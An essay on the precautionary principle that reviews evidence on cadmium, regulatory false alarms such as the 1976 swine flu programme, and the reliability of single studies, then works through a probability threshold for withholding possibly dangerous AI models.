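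Stayner and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger among men hired after 1940, although it should have been weaker if arsenic were responsible. They analysed Mexican-American workers separately because those workers smoked less. Among the other men, the odds of lung cancer rose from 0.32 in the lowest exposure group to 2.81 and then 4.70 as exposure increased. These figures rest on only twelve deaths, and the highest exposure group had none, though fewer than one was expected. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) estimated that arsenic in the plant would have caused at most one lung cancer death, whereas the workforce had about eight more than expected.

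Other researchers were not persuaded. Lamm and colleagues compared 25 men who had died of lung cancer with workers hired at about the same time, and found that the two groups had almost identical exposure to cadmium. IARC found this hard to explain, because Lamm's team had used the same exposure records as the earlier study, and suspected a flaw in how the team had analysed the matched groups. In 1997 Sorahan and Lancashire used more detailed job histories to separate men with high and low exposure to arsenic. They found a significant excess of lung cancer only where cadmium and high levels of arsenic had occurred together. Among men with little or no exposure to arsenic, the link with cadmium was weak. Sorahan later argued that arsenic, not cadmium, had caused the cancers at the plant, but IARC found this unconvincing.

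Experiments on rats avoid this problem because the experimenter controls what goes into the air. In 1983 Takenaka and colleagues had rats breathe cadmium chloride for 18 months. None of the 38 unexposed rats developed lung cancer, compared with 6 of 39 at the lowest dose, 20 of 38 at the middle dose and 25 of 35 at the highest. Hamsters in later experiments did not develop lung tumours, so rats may be unusually sensitive. But a Belgian study of people living near zinc smelters also linked cadmium to lung cancer, and arsenic alone did not seem to explain the result.

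Arsenic probably made cadmium look more dangerous than it was at the American plant. Verougstraete and colleagues also found a lower risk in workers exposed to cadmium without arsenic or nickel. The human evidence against cadmium alone is therefore weaker than readers might expect from a Group 1 label, but combined with the rat evidence, it is much stronger than the evidence about prostate cancer ever was.

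### Kidneys, bones and itai-itai disease

The evidence of kidney damage is older and less disputed. Workers at the two British alloy plants commonly had protein in their urine before 1950. The body stores much of its cadmium in the kidneys, which probably take 10 to 20 years to clear half of any given amount. This helps explain why, as IARC notes, the kidneys can keep deteriorating after exposure stops.

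The most notorious cadmium poisoning happened in Toyama Prefecture, Japan, where a mine polluted the Jinzu River and farmers downstream used the water on their rice fields. The cadmium damaged people's kidneys, causing their bodies to lose minerals that bones need. The victims, mostly older women, developed bones so soft that they could break under slight strain. The illness became known as *itai-itai*, "it hurts, it hurts", after the victims' cries of pain. In 1968 the Japanese government recognised cadmium as the cause, with pregnancy, ageing and a lack of calcium as contributing factors.

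Cadmium fumes also cause lung damage other than cancer. Davison, Newman Taylor and colleagues (1988), in *Cadmium fume inhalation and emphysema*, found that the more cadmium workers had inhaled over their careers, the less well their lungs transferred gas, with no sign of a safe threshold. They estimated that 40 years at the British workplace limit of the time, 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, would reduce lung function by an amount consistent with the emphysema they had seen in these workers.

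### Why the limits got tighter

The battery factory installed extensive exhaust ventilation in 1950, fifteen years before Potts's paper. Cadmium in the air of its dustiest workshops fell from 600–2,800 micrograms per cubic metre in 1949 to about 50 after 1975. The prostate evidence had already weakened by 1992, when OSHA cited lung cancer and kidney damage in cutting the American workplace limit from 100 micrograms for fumes and 200 for dust to 5 for both. The European Union restricted cadmium in consumer products, and IARC reports that its use in pigments, plastics and coatings declined because of such rules and wider concern about its toxicity.

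Limits on cadmium in food also became stricter. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable weekly intake of 2.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to protect the kidneys, replacing an international figure of 7. The average European who eats meat takes in about 2.3, just under that limit, and vegetarians take in an estimated 5.4.

None of these limits depended on prostate cancer. A restriction on cadmium protects against all the harms the metal causes, so it can remain in place even if a claim about one disease fails. Chen and colleagues reported no link with prostate cancer, but said their result should not change efforts to reduce exposure at work and in the environment.

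A British decision on compensation shows the same distinction. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Cadmium and Genito-urinary Cancers* (2009) considered whether cadmium workers with prostate, bladder or kidney cancer should qualify for a state benefit. The council required evidence that the work at least doubled the risk, since only then is any one worker's cancer at least as likely as not to have come from the job. If cadmium raised the risk of prostate cancer by 30 percent, it would be responsible for 30 of every 130 cases among the workers, and a claim would fail even though the harm was real. The council found the evidence insufficient for all three cancers. It also noted that work with cadmium remained strictly controlled, which was consistent with its finding because the decision to limit workers' exposure rests on different evidence from the decision to compensate them.

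Officials could abuse this distinction. Someone who wants to keep a restriction can nearly always name another harm that nobody has ruled out, so the conditions for lifting it need to specify which harms count. With cadmium, doctors had recorded kidney damage before anyone suspected prostate cancer, so no one had to look for another harm when the prostate claim weakened. The kidney damage would have justified controls on the dust even if Potts had never counted the deaths.

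## How often do early warnings turn out to be false?

Early findings about both caffeine and cadmium did not hold up, but two examples cannot show how common such failures are. Critics of the precautionary principle think they are very common, and that officials who act early will regulate many harmless things. The European Environment Agency looked for evidence of this while preparing its first volume of case studies on precaution, published in 2001. Every case in the volume was a false negative, so the editors invited industry to send examples of false positives, but they received no suitable ones.

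In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which somebody had alleged needless regulation, and agreed with the allegation in four. They built on a paper they had published with a colleague in 2007.

### Eighty-eight alleged mistakes

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from four works. For each case, Hansen and Tickner looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then for one from a national agency, and only then for individual papers.

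A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if it involved an actual regulatory measure, even just a label, and later evidence ruled out the suspected risk with "high confidence". That phrase comes from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means a probability of at least 67 percent. Cases on which expert panels disagreed were usually rejected.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
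| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites in bacon and ham involve a trade-off. They protect against botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but scientists found that they can also turn into carcinogens called nitrosamines. In the late 1970s Americans debated whether to ban nitrites. Instead of banning them, the US government made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a close chemical relative, to hinder the reaction that produces nitrosamines. Within a year after government monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Two critics had listed nitrites among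 the greatest unfounded scares of recent times, but it is hard to see what else they would have wanted the government to do.

Neither caffeine nor cadmium would count as a regulatory false positive under this scheme. Cadmium would go under "risk defined too narrowly", which seems right because it damages the kidneys whether or not it harms the prostate. The FDA's warning about caffeine in pregnancy would probably count as an alarm without regulation, since the agency only gave advice and never finalised a rule. That classification is less satisfying, because the advice reached millions of women.

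### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza. One of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. New strains tended to appear at the end of one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. Officials at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) also knew of theories that major epidemics came in regular cycles, which made the late 1970s look dangerous.

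When the CDC's vaccine committee met in March, most members wanted to vaccinate the whole country as soon as possible. One member, uneasy about injecting foreign material into 200 million people, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer signal of a pandemic. The committee never properly debated his suggestion. The CDC's director and a few members discussed it during a break and rejected it because people could fall ill and die before the vaccine reached them. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 the flu had arrived earlier than expected and people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

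President Ford asked Congress for $135 million, saying that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution". Evidence against the alarm was already appearing. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. An American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The programme went ahead and vaccinated 40 million people.

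It stopped in December because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The CDC had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The CDC kept open the option of restarting if the pandemic came, but swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost another $100 million in compensation and legal work. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion. Partly for that reason, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was a mistake, even with hindsight. They also credit the programme with a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding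 of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Most of the damage came from injecting the vaccine rather than from making it. Stockpiling it would have avoided the nerve disease and nearly all the lawsuits, but vaccination would have started later if the virus returned. The government could have shortened that delay by sending doses to the states in advance. The delay might still have been too dangerous, but the committee did not try to estimate it, and that was a worse failure than guessing wrong about the virus.

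### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States decided to require a warning label on products containing it. Nobody could have known then that the mechanism behind the tumours appears to be irrelevant to humans. Scientists concluded this later, and the government dropped the label.

The false alarm did fairly little harm because saccharin stayed on sale and anyone who doubted the warning could ignore it. Hansen and Tickner do not estimate its cost, and they credit it with a benefit because saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other, more expensive low-calorie sweeteners. Counting this as a benefit is generous, since someone who switched to a more expensive sweetener because of a groundless warning was worse off unless the new one tasted better.

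Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The FDA approved it for canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew the approval in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. People who wanted to use the technology then had to show that it was safe, but the usual tests didn't work. Irradiation creates many new compounds in food, and nobody could isolate them all to test each one. To allow for the usual safety margin, researchers tried feeding animals food irradiated at very high doses, but the animals refused to eat it.

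In 1981 the WHO reviewed existing studies and concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. The FDA then examined more than 400 animal studies, found only five good enough to support safety on their own, and approved irradiated spices in 1983. According to the US Department of Agriculture, irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Delaying approval probably cost less than this estimate implies, because shoppers have been reluctant to buy irradiated food even where it is legal, and cleaner factories can also reduce food poisoning.

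The fourth case is Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because of the weather. This case hardly fits the definition, since the risk was real and the department had only overestimated it.

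The four mistakes lasted for very different lengths of time. The flu and blight forecasts concerned a particular season, and once it had passed, everybody could see that they were wrong. The suspicions about saccharin and irradiated food had no such end date, so they lasted until scientists had done enough work to dispel them. That took about fifteen years for irradiated bacon and spices, where the burden of proof was on those who wanted to sell them.

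### How much the count of four can show

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) concludes from the same 88 cases that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

The definition places the burden of proof on the critics of regulation, so every unsettled case counts against them. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had acted on every one, there would be 36 false positives out of 88 instead of four. That is an extreme assumption, but scientists so rarely declare anything harmless that many of these cases may never be settled. Reason's *Coffee Not a Possible Human Carcinogen After All* points out that IARC had rated only one of 989 agents "probably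 not carcinogenic". IARC listed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer in 1991, and when it withdrew that rating 25 years later, it moved coffee only to "not classifiable".

The study also leaves out alarms that no government acted on. In 1981 researchers reported a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, and wrote that coffee might account for a substantial proportion of American cases if the link was causal. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (Blair, Saracci and colleagues, 2009) recounts that other teams quickly tested this and did not confirm it. Another excluded false alarm did more harm. A small study in 1998 suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell, although health agencies everywhere kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving such cases out makes sense when measuring how often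 regulators are wrong, but they should be included when measuring how often warnings are wrong.

Hansen and Tickner were also not entirely consistent about which harms to consider. They rejected the complaint about nuclear power partly because of radioactive waste and the price of the electricity, which have little to do with whether living near a reactor is dangerous. But for irradiated food, they considered only the health of consumers, because they could not rule out risks to workers or from terrorism, and on that basis they called it a false positive.

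The harshest published criticism concerns the 28 "real" risks, which include monosodium glutamate alongside global warming and second-hand smoke. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the project was an excellent idea but objected to its criteria. Cox said the team had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria can make a nonexistent risk count as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

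The team replied in the same journal, and Hansen and Tickner responded again to the charge of subjectivity in their chapter. They accept that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently, but say that they made their categories transparent so that anyone could repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases the main finding should hold. The second argument is weak, because a large number of cases evens out random errors but not the errors in one direction that Cox alleged.

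Even so, Cox's criticism weakens the count of four false positives less than it seems to. A case with poor evidence of harm is unsettled, and it becomes a false positive only if someone shows that the harm is absent. If Cox were right about half of the 28 real risks, those 14 cases would raise the number of unsettled cases from 32 to 46, and there would still be four false positives.

The bigger problem is that Hansen and Tickner didn't sample from all the warnings that governments received. They write that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they are comparing a list of critics' complaints with a set of disasters that the European Environment Agency's editors picked. Four out of 88 is a useful measure of how often the critics were demonstrably right, but it is not an error rate for precaution.

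The low count of false positives may also reflect how seldom governments act early. Hansen and Tickner suggest this explanation, saying that court challenges, cost-benefit requirements and fear of industry discourage agencies from regulating on uncertain evidence. If so, an agency that began to act on weaker evidence should expect more false positives than the record contains.

### Why single findings so often fail

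Individual medical studies have a much worse record. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 clinical studies, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of those claims, found weaker or more limited benefits for another seven, and confirmed 20. The other 11 had not been seriously tested. So 14 of the 34 tested claims, or 41 percent, failed at least in part.

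Claims from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, failed much less often than claims from other studies. Nine of the 39 claims from randomised trials failed, compared with five of the six from studies without randomisation.

The statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr found an even worse record when they looked at 52 claims from observational studies, in which researchers watch people who have made their own choices. Other researchers had later tested all 52 claims in randomised trials. According to Young and Miller (2014), in *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?*, none of them held up, and in five cases the trial found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. The claims came from only 12 articles, which is too few to treat zero as the general success rate.

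Some of the reasons for false warnings are well understood. A team that asks 100 questions about harmless foods will get about five "significant" answers by chance at the usual threshold. Analysts can also choose which background factors, such as age or smoking, to adjust for. Ten factors allow 1,024 combinations, and one of them may well produce an interesting result. Journals prefer to publish interesting results. *Young and Karr propose ways to improve how observational studies are conducted* (2011) describes a remedy in which a journal would accept or reject a paper based on part of the data, then publish the results of repeating the analysis on the part the researchers had set aside. This is the same safeguard as counting only the new prostate cancers at the cadmium factory.

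These failure rates apply only loosely to warnings, because most of the claims were about benefits. Ioannidis excluded studies of risk factors, and researchers can rarely run a trial to test whether something injures people. Some of the claims that failed had wrongly reassured people about a risk. A study of 48,470 nurses had suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women from heart disease, but later trials found that it increased the risk.

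Observational studies can also miss real harm. Blair and colleagues, a group of fifteen epidemiologists, stress that poor records can easily hide a hazard. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 workers, 200 breathe a dust that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50 percent, and the company's records misclassify a fifth of each group. The "exposed" group then contains 160 workers who breathed the dust and 160 who didn't, while the "unexposed" group contains 40 who breathed it and 640 who didn't. Researchers comparing the two groups would see an extra risk of only about 20 percent, which they could easily dismiss as chance.

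A missed hazard is also less likely to be discovered than a false alarm. Other researchers tend to recheck a frightening result, as they did with the coffee study, but may never recheck a reassuring one. We should therefore expect false alarms to be overrepresented among the known errors.

### From one study to several

Even if single findings often turn out to be false, regulations based on false alarms can still be rare, because authorities usually wait for more than one study. Blair and colleagues write that governments act on a single study only in extraordinary circumstances. To their knowledge, IARC has never declared anything a human carcinogen based on just one. *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, a paper on power lines and childhood leukaemia, compares epidemiological studies to medical screening tests. Most people who screen positive are healthy, so doctors order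 further tests before they operate.

Suppose researchers suspect 100 substances, of which ten are harmful. Suppose also that each study detects a harmful substance 80 percent of the time and wrongly implicates a harmless one 20 percent of the time. The table gives the average result if an authority acts only when every study it requires is positive.

| Positive studies required | Harmful substances restricted | Harmless substances restricted | Share of restrictions that are mistaken |
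|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| Two | 6.4 | 3.6 | 36% |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.7 | 12% |

In this research, most first findings could be false even though most restrictions are justified. But a regulator who waits for three studies also misses almost half of the harmful substances, while one who acts on the first study misses a fifth.

The calculation assumes that errors in different studies are independent, but often they aren't. Repeating a study reduces the risk of a chance result, but only a different kind of study can show that the method was misleading. More rat experiments, however careful, would have confirmed that saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats without showing whether it does so in people. Repeating the caffeine experiment, again with a stomach tube, would have produced more missing toes.

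The swine flu programme fits this account. The government acted on a single outbreak at one army base, and later evidence from Britain and the monkeys suggested the warning was false. This was the most costly of the four false positives, and the one in which officials had the least time to wait for a second outbreak.

### Using these rates in a new field

No percentage from this research can serve as a base rate for warnings about something new. The share of false warnings depends on how many suspected dangers are real, how error-prone the tests are, and how much evidence an authority requires before imposing a restriction. All three vary by field, and the last is a policy choice. In the invented example, changing only the authority's rule changes the share of false warnings from 69 percent to 12 percent.

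A rougher lesson does carry over. An alarming result that nobody has repeated is quite likely to be wrong or exaggerated, but it becomes much more credible when a different method produces the same result. Each field has to find out how much more credible from its own record.

A record of warnings about AI models would have to be broader than Hansen and Tickner's. They counted only government action, so their figures would leave out a developer that withheld its own model because of a mistaken test result. Anyone who wants a base rate of false warnings for AI will need to log every serious warning when it is made, including those that lead to no restriction, and note then what later result would show it was false.

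## When does acting on weak evidence cost less than waiting?

A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. When a smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen, the cause is usually burnt toast, but it makes sense to check because checking takes a minute and a fire can destroy the house. Restricting a product is more burdensome than checking a kitchen, so it requires stronger evidence. A short formula shows how strong that evidence needs to be.

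### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a product is harmful. Let C be the cost of restricting it if it is harmless, and H the loss that a restriction avoids if it is harmful, after subtracting what the restriction itself costs. An authority that restricts the product wastes C if the product is harmless, so the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × C. An authority that leaves the product alone loses H if it is harmful, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × H. Restricting is cheaper when

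p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + H)

If needlessly restricting a safe product is as bad as missing a real danger, the authority should restrict only products that are more likely than not to be harmful. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad, the authority should restrict products with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

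Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. The doctor prescribes antibiotics if the infection is likely enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms. Pauker and Kassirer worked out this threshold probability for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes it as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same formula with different letters. B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

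Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. If a doctor treating a patient who has had a blood clot defines the disease as the next clot, and also counts that clot as damage the disease does, the clot is counted twice. The equivalent mistake with an AI model is to confuse the chance that it has a dangerous capability with the chance of a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 90, and a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of leading to one. H is 9 if p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and 90 if p is the probability of a disaster. Someone who combines the smaller probability with the smaller loss will underestimate the danger by a factor of ten.

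The answer also depends on who bears the losses. A developer that withholds a model loses the sales, but most of the damage from a dangerous model falls on other people. Suppose the public's threshold is 10 percent. If the developer bears all of C but only a tenth of H, its threshold is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53 percent. A rational company would then release some models that the public should want withheld.

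### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has built a model that may be able to break into hospital computers on its own. Keeping a harmless model off the market for a year costs 1 unit (say, a billion dollars), while keeping a dangerous one off the market avoids a net loss of 9 units. Holding the model back is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10 percent. About 5 percent of models like this one are dangerous, so without further evidence the developer should release it.

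The developer then runs a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and 190 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 40/230, or 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Releasing a flagged model has an expected loss of 0.174 × 9, or 1.57, and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.826 × 1, or 0.83.

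Most restrictions based on this test would be mistakes, because 190 of the 230 flagged models are harmless. Restricting the flagged models is still better than ignoring the test. If restricting a harmless model counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one counts as a loss of 9, the total loss would be 450 (50 × 9) from releasing all 1,000 models and 950 from restricting them all. Restricting only the flagged models would reduce the total to 280, with 190 from the harmless models restricted and 90 from the 10 dangerous models the test missed.

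Next, the developer retests the flagged model with a better method that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether the model is dangerous or not. The result is negative. The retest would wrongly clear 4 of the 40 dangerous models that the first test flagged and correctly clear 171 of the 190 harmless ones. The chance that the model is dangerous is now 4/175, or about 2 percent, so the developer should lift the restriction.

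A weaker retest leads to a different decision. If it catches only 30 percent of dangerous models, it clears 28 of the 40, along with the same 171 harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 14 percent chance (28/199) of being dangerous, so the restriction should stay.

| Evidence so far | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Positive first test | 40 | 190 | 17% |
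| Positive first test, negative good retest | 4 | 171 | 2% |
| Positive first test, negative weak retest | 28 | 171 | 14% |

The weak retest is a waste of money, because the developer should keep the restriction whatever the result. A negative result would justify lifting the restriction only if the retest caught at least 53 percent of dangerous models. Three negative results in a row from the weak retest could also justify lifting it, because they would lower the chance of danger to 9 percent, but only if the retests made independent errors.

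A condition for lifting a restriction should require more than a passed test. It should also specify how often the test would catch the danger if it were there.

### Why a short restriction needs less evidence

In the example, C is the cost of a one-year restriction. If the restriction were likely to last three years, C would be 3, and with H still at 9 the threshold would be 3/12, or 25 percent. The positive first test brought the chance of danger to only 17 percent, so it would no longer justify a restriction.

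If the developer could run the good retest after three months, the loss from holding back a harmless model would usually be only 0.25 of a year. The retest would wrongly keep one harmless model in ten off the market for the other nine months, which adds 0.1 × 0.75 and brings the average loss to 0.325. It would also wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten, so the loss avoided would fall from 9 to about 8.1. The threshold is then 0.325/(0.325 + 8.1), or about 4 percent. An untested model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should hold back even an untested model for three months.

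This arithmetic underlies Randall's proposal that starting a remedy should require less evidence if the remedy is likely to produce new evidence. The proposal works only if people can rely on the restriction ending. If an agency has a record of leaving temporary measures in place for ten years, C must be calculated over ten years, whatever the agency announces. A three-month pause without a retest is no better, because the developer would learn nothing and would only postpone the harm.

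Waiting also changes H. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves. It compares AI to a pandemic, where closing borders does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is, and much less once it has spread. Suppose our developer releases the flagged model and runs the good retest afterwards. A positive result would raise the chance of danger to 36/55, or 65 percent. But if users had copied the model by then, and restricting it could avoid a loss of only 0.5, the threshold would be 1/1.5, or 67 percent, so even this much better evidence would not justify restricting the model.

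### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open until more information arrives. Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year. Many economists now call this benefit option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains option value with a piece of land that its owner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Development is permanent, and the owner will later learn how much the land is worth in each use. Only an owner who has waited can act on this information by choosing the better use. Option value is the average payoff from choosing after learning, minus the highest average payoff from choosing beforehand. It can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information.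 Fisher admits to being among the generations of cost-benefit analysts who left option value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average.

The same reasoning applies to the untested model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, if its developer plans to release it as an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 minus 0.05 × 9, or 0.50. Suppose that three months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting gives up a quarter of the year's expected benefit, about 0.24, but avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, so its expected value is 0.71. The developer should wait, even though releasing the model now would be better than never releasing it.

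This argument holds even for people who don't mind risk, because they should still wait for information that is worth more than the delay. Many people do dislike risk. Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs 20 cents less on average.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". That assumption fits a laboratory test, but some dangers of an AI model may only become visible when many people use it, so withholding the model would also prevent people from discovering them. Choices are also rarely all or nothing, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions change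 when development can be partial. For example, a developer could give the model to a few hundred vetted customers, and might learn more from them in a month than from a year of private testing. A member of the 1976 swine flu committee proposed a similar middle course, which was to make the vaccine and store it.

Restrictions can cause irreversible losses too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the harm it prevents, for instance when a company has to buy equipment with no other use. Deaths among patients waiting for regulators to study a useful drug are also permanent. Delay has option value only when the choices it preserves are worth more than those it destroys, so regulators need to know more than whether a danger is irreversible to decide whether to restrict.

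### Risks that come from restricting

Sunstein's main objection to precaution is that restrictions create their own risks. Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation. Sunstein argues that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Ground-level ozone probably harms people's lungs, but some evidence suggests it also protects against skin cancer and cataracts, so the principle would require governments both to reduce it and to leave it alone.

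The objection defeats any rule that considers only the product's risks, but it doesn't defeat the threshold formula, because C includes the harm a restriction causes. The model that can break into hospital computers might also help hospitals find and fix security weaknesses. If losing that help raises C from 1 to 2, the threshold rises to 2/11, or 18 percent. The chance of danger after the first test was 17 percent, which is below the new threshold, so the developer should now release the model. A dispute about a restriction's side effects can therefore matter as much as a dispute about the test.

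People tend to underestimate those side effects. Sunstein attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size. A patient injured by a new drug can tell a journalist, but when someone dies because a better drug is still awaiting approval, the patient and relatives have probably never heard of the drug.

The bias can also go in the other direction. Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, complains that experts who study such trade-offs look for the bad side effects of regulation but not the good ones. Manson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that this is a complaint about the experts, not about weighing trade-offs. Manson is right, but whoever estimates C should still subtract the benefits. For example, security work that a hospital does because of a false alarm may stop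 a different attack.

The legal scholar Frank Cross argued in 1996 that precaution often makes people less safe. It can do so directly, as in Sandin and colleagues' example of a poor country that stops using a pesticide and loses its crops. They also describe an indirect effect, which Cross had reviewed in 1995. Regulation costs money, and poorer people are less healthy. This effect is real in principle but hard to measure for any particular rule, and it applies to every expensive policy, not only precautionary ones.

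Sandin and colleagues reply that a decision-maker who ignores the lost crops has framed the problem too narrowly and would go wrong with any decision rule. They recommend applying the precautionary principle to precautions as well. Steel doesn't think this is enough, because a decision-maker who considers both the poison and the famine may find each serious and plausible enough to require precaution. The principle would then recommend both banning the pesticide and not banning it.

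### Making the principle precise

Many critics say the precautionary principle is too vague to use. Sandin and colleagues partly agree. They write that other decision rules are worded just as vaguely, but that courts and agencies have spent years working out what those rules mean. To make the precautionary principle usable, its supporters would have to state which hazards it covers, how much evidence it requires, what measures it calls for, and whether those measures are mandatory or only permitted. A law could cover all four points without stating when the measures should end, so a restriction could stay in place after the evidence for it no longer held up.

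Steel tries to make the precautionary principle precise without putting a number on every cost. In this account, each version of the principle combines a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution, all of which can be adjusted. An acceptable version must pass two tests. Consistency requires that a version that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

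Steel's main example is climate change. Warming could severely harm many millions of people, which Steel calls a catastrophe. A carbon tax might reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which Steel says would not be a catastrophe. A rule against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and gives no reason to oppose it.

In the hospital example, the rule might be "withhold any model that a test links to deaths in hospitals". If there is equally good evidence that withholding the model would also cause deaths, the rule contradicts itself. The developer would then have to require more evidence of danger or find a milder precaution, such as supplying the model only to hospital security teams. This guards against Sunstein's objection because the restriction has to meet the same standard as the model.

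One of Manson's two criticisms of this approach is that Steel never defines "catastrophe", so it is unclear how to compare a disaster for health with a disaster for the economy. This gap is serious because people who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe will also disagree about which precautions are consistent, much as they would have disagreed about the sizes of C and H.

The other criticism is that caution enters at several stages. Steel wants scientists to consider the consequences of errors when deciding how much evidence is enough, and then wants officials to judge the scientists' report by a precautionary rule. In the hospital example, the 10 percent threshold already reflects how bad a missed danger would be. If the testers also raised the 17 percent to 30 to be safe, the developer would unknowingly be cautious twice. Testers can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and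 their error rates, and leaving the caution to whoever sets the threshold.

### When nobody can defend a probability

The example assumed that 5 percent of similar models are dangerous. For a new kind of danger, there may be no record on which to base that figure, and two experts could honestly estimate it at 1 percent and 40 percent.

Often a developer doesn't need an exact figure for p, only to know which side of the threshold it falls on. If every reasonable estimate lies between 12 and 40 percent, a developer with a threshold of 10 percent should restrict the model, whichever estimate is right. The decision is harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that might be able to suffer. If we can't tell whether the probability of sentience is above the threshold, we can't be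 confident we are applying the precautionary principle correctly.

When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, the restriction stays until the highest reasonable estimate falls below the threshold. If the authority bears it, the restriction ends unless the lowest reasonable estimate is above the threshold. A restriction with fewer drawbacks is easier to justify, because it lowers the threshold and leaves fewer estimates below it.

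C and H can be just as uncertain as p. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. According to Sunstein, the limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. So each life saved could cost anywhere from about $2 million to about $40 million.

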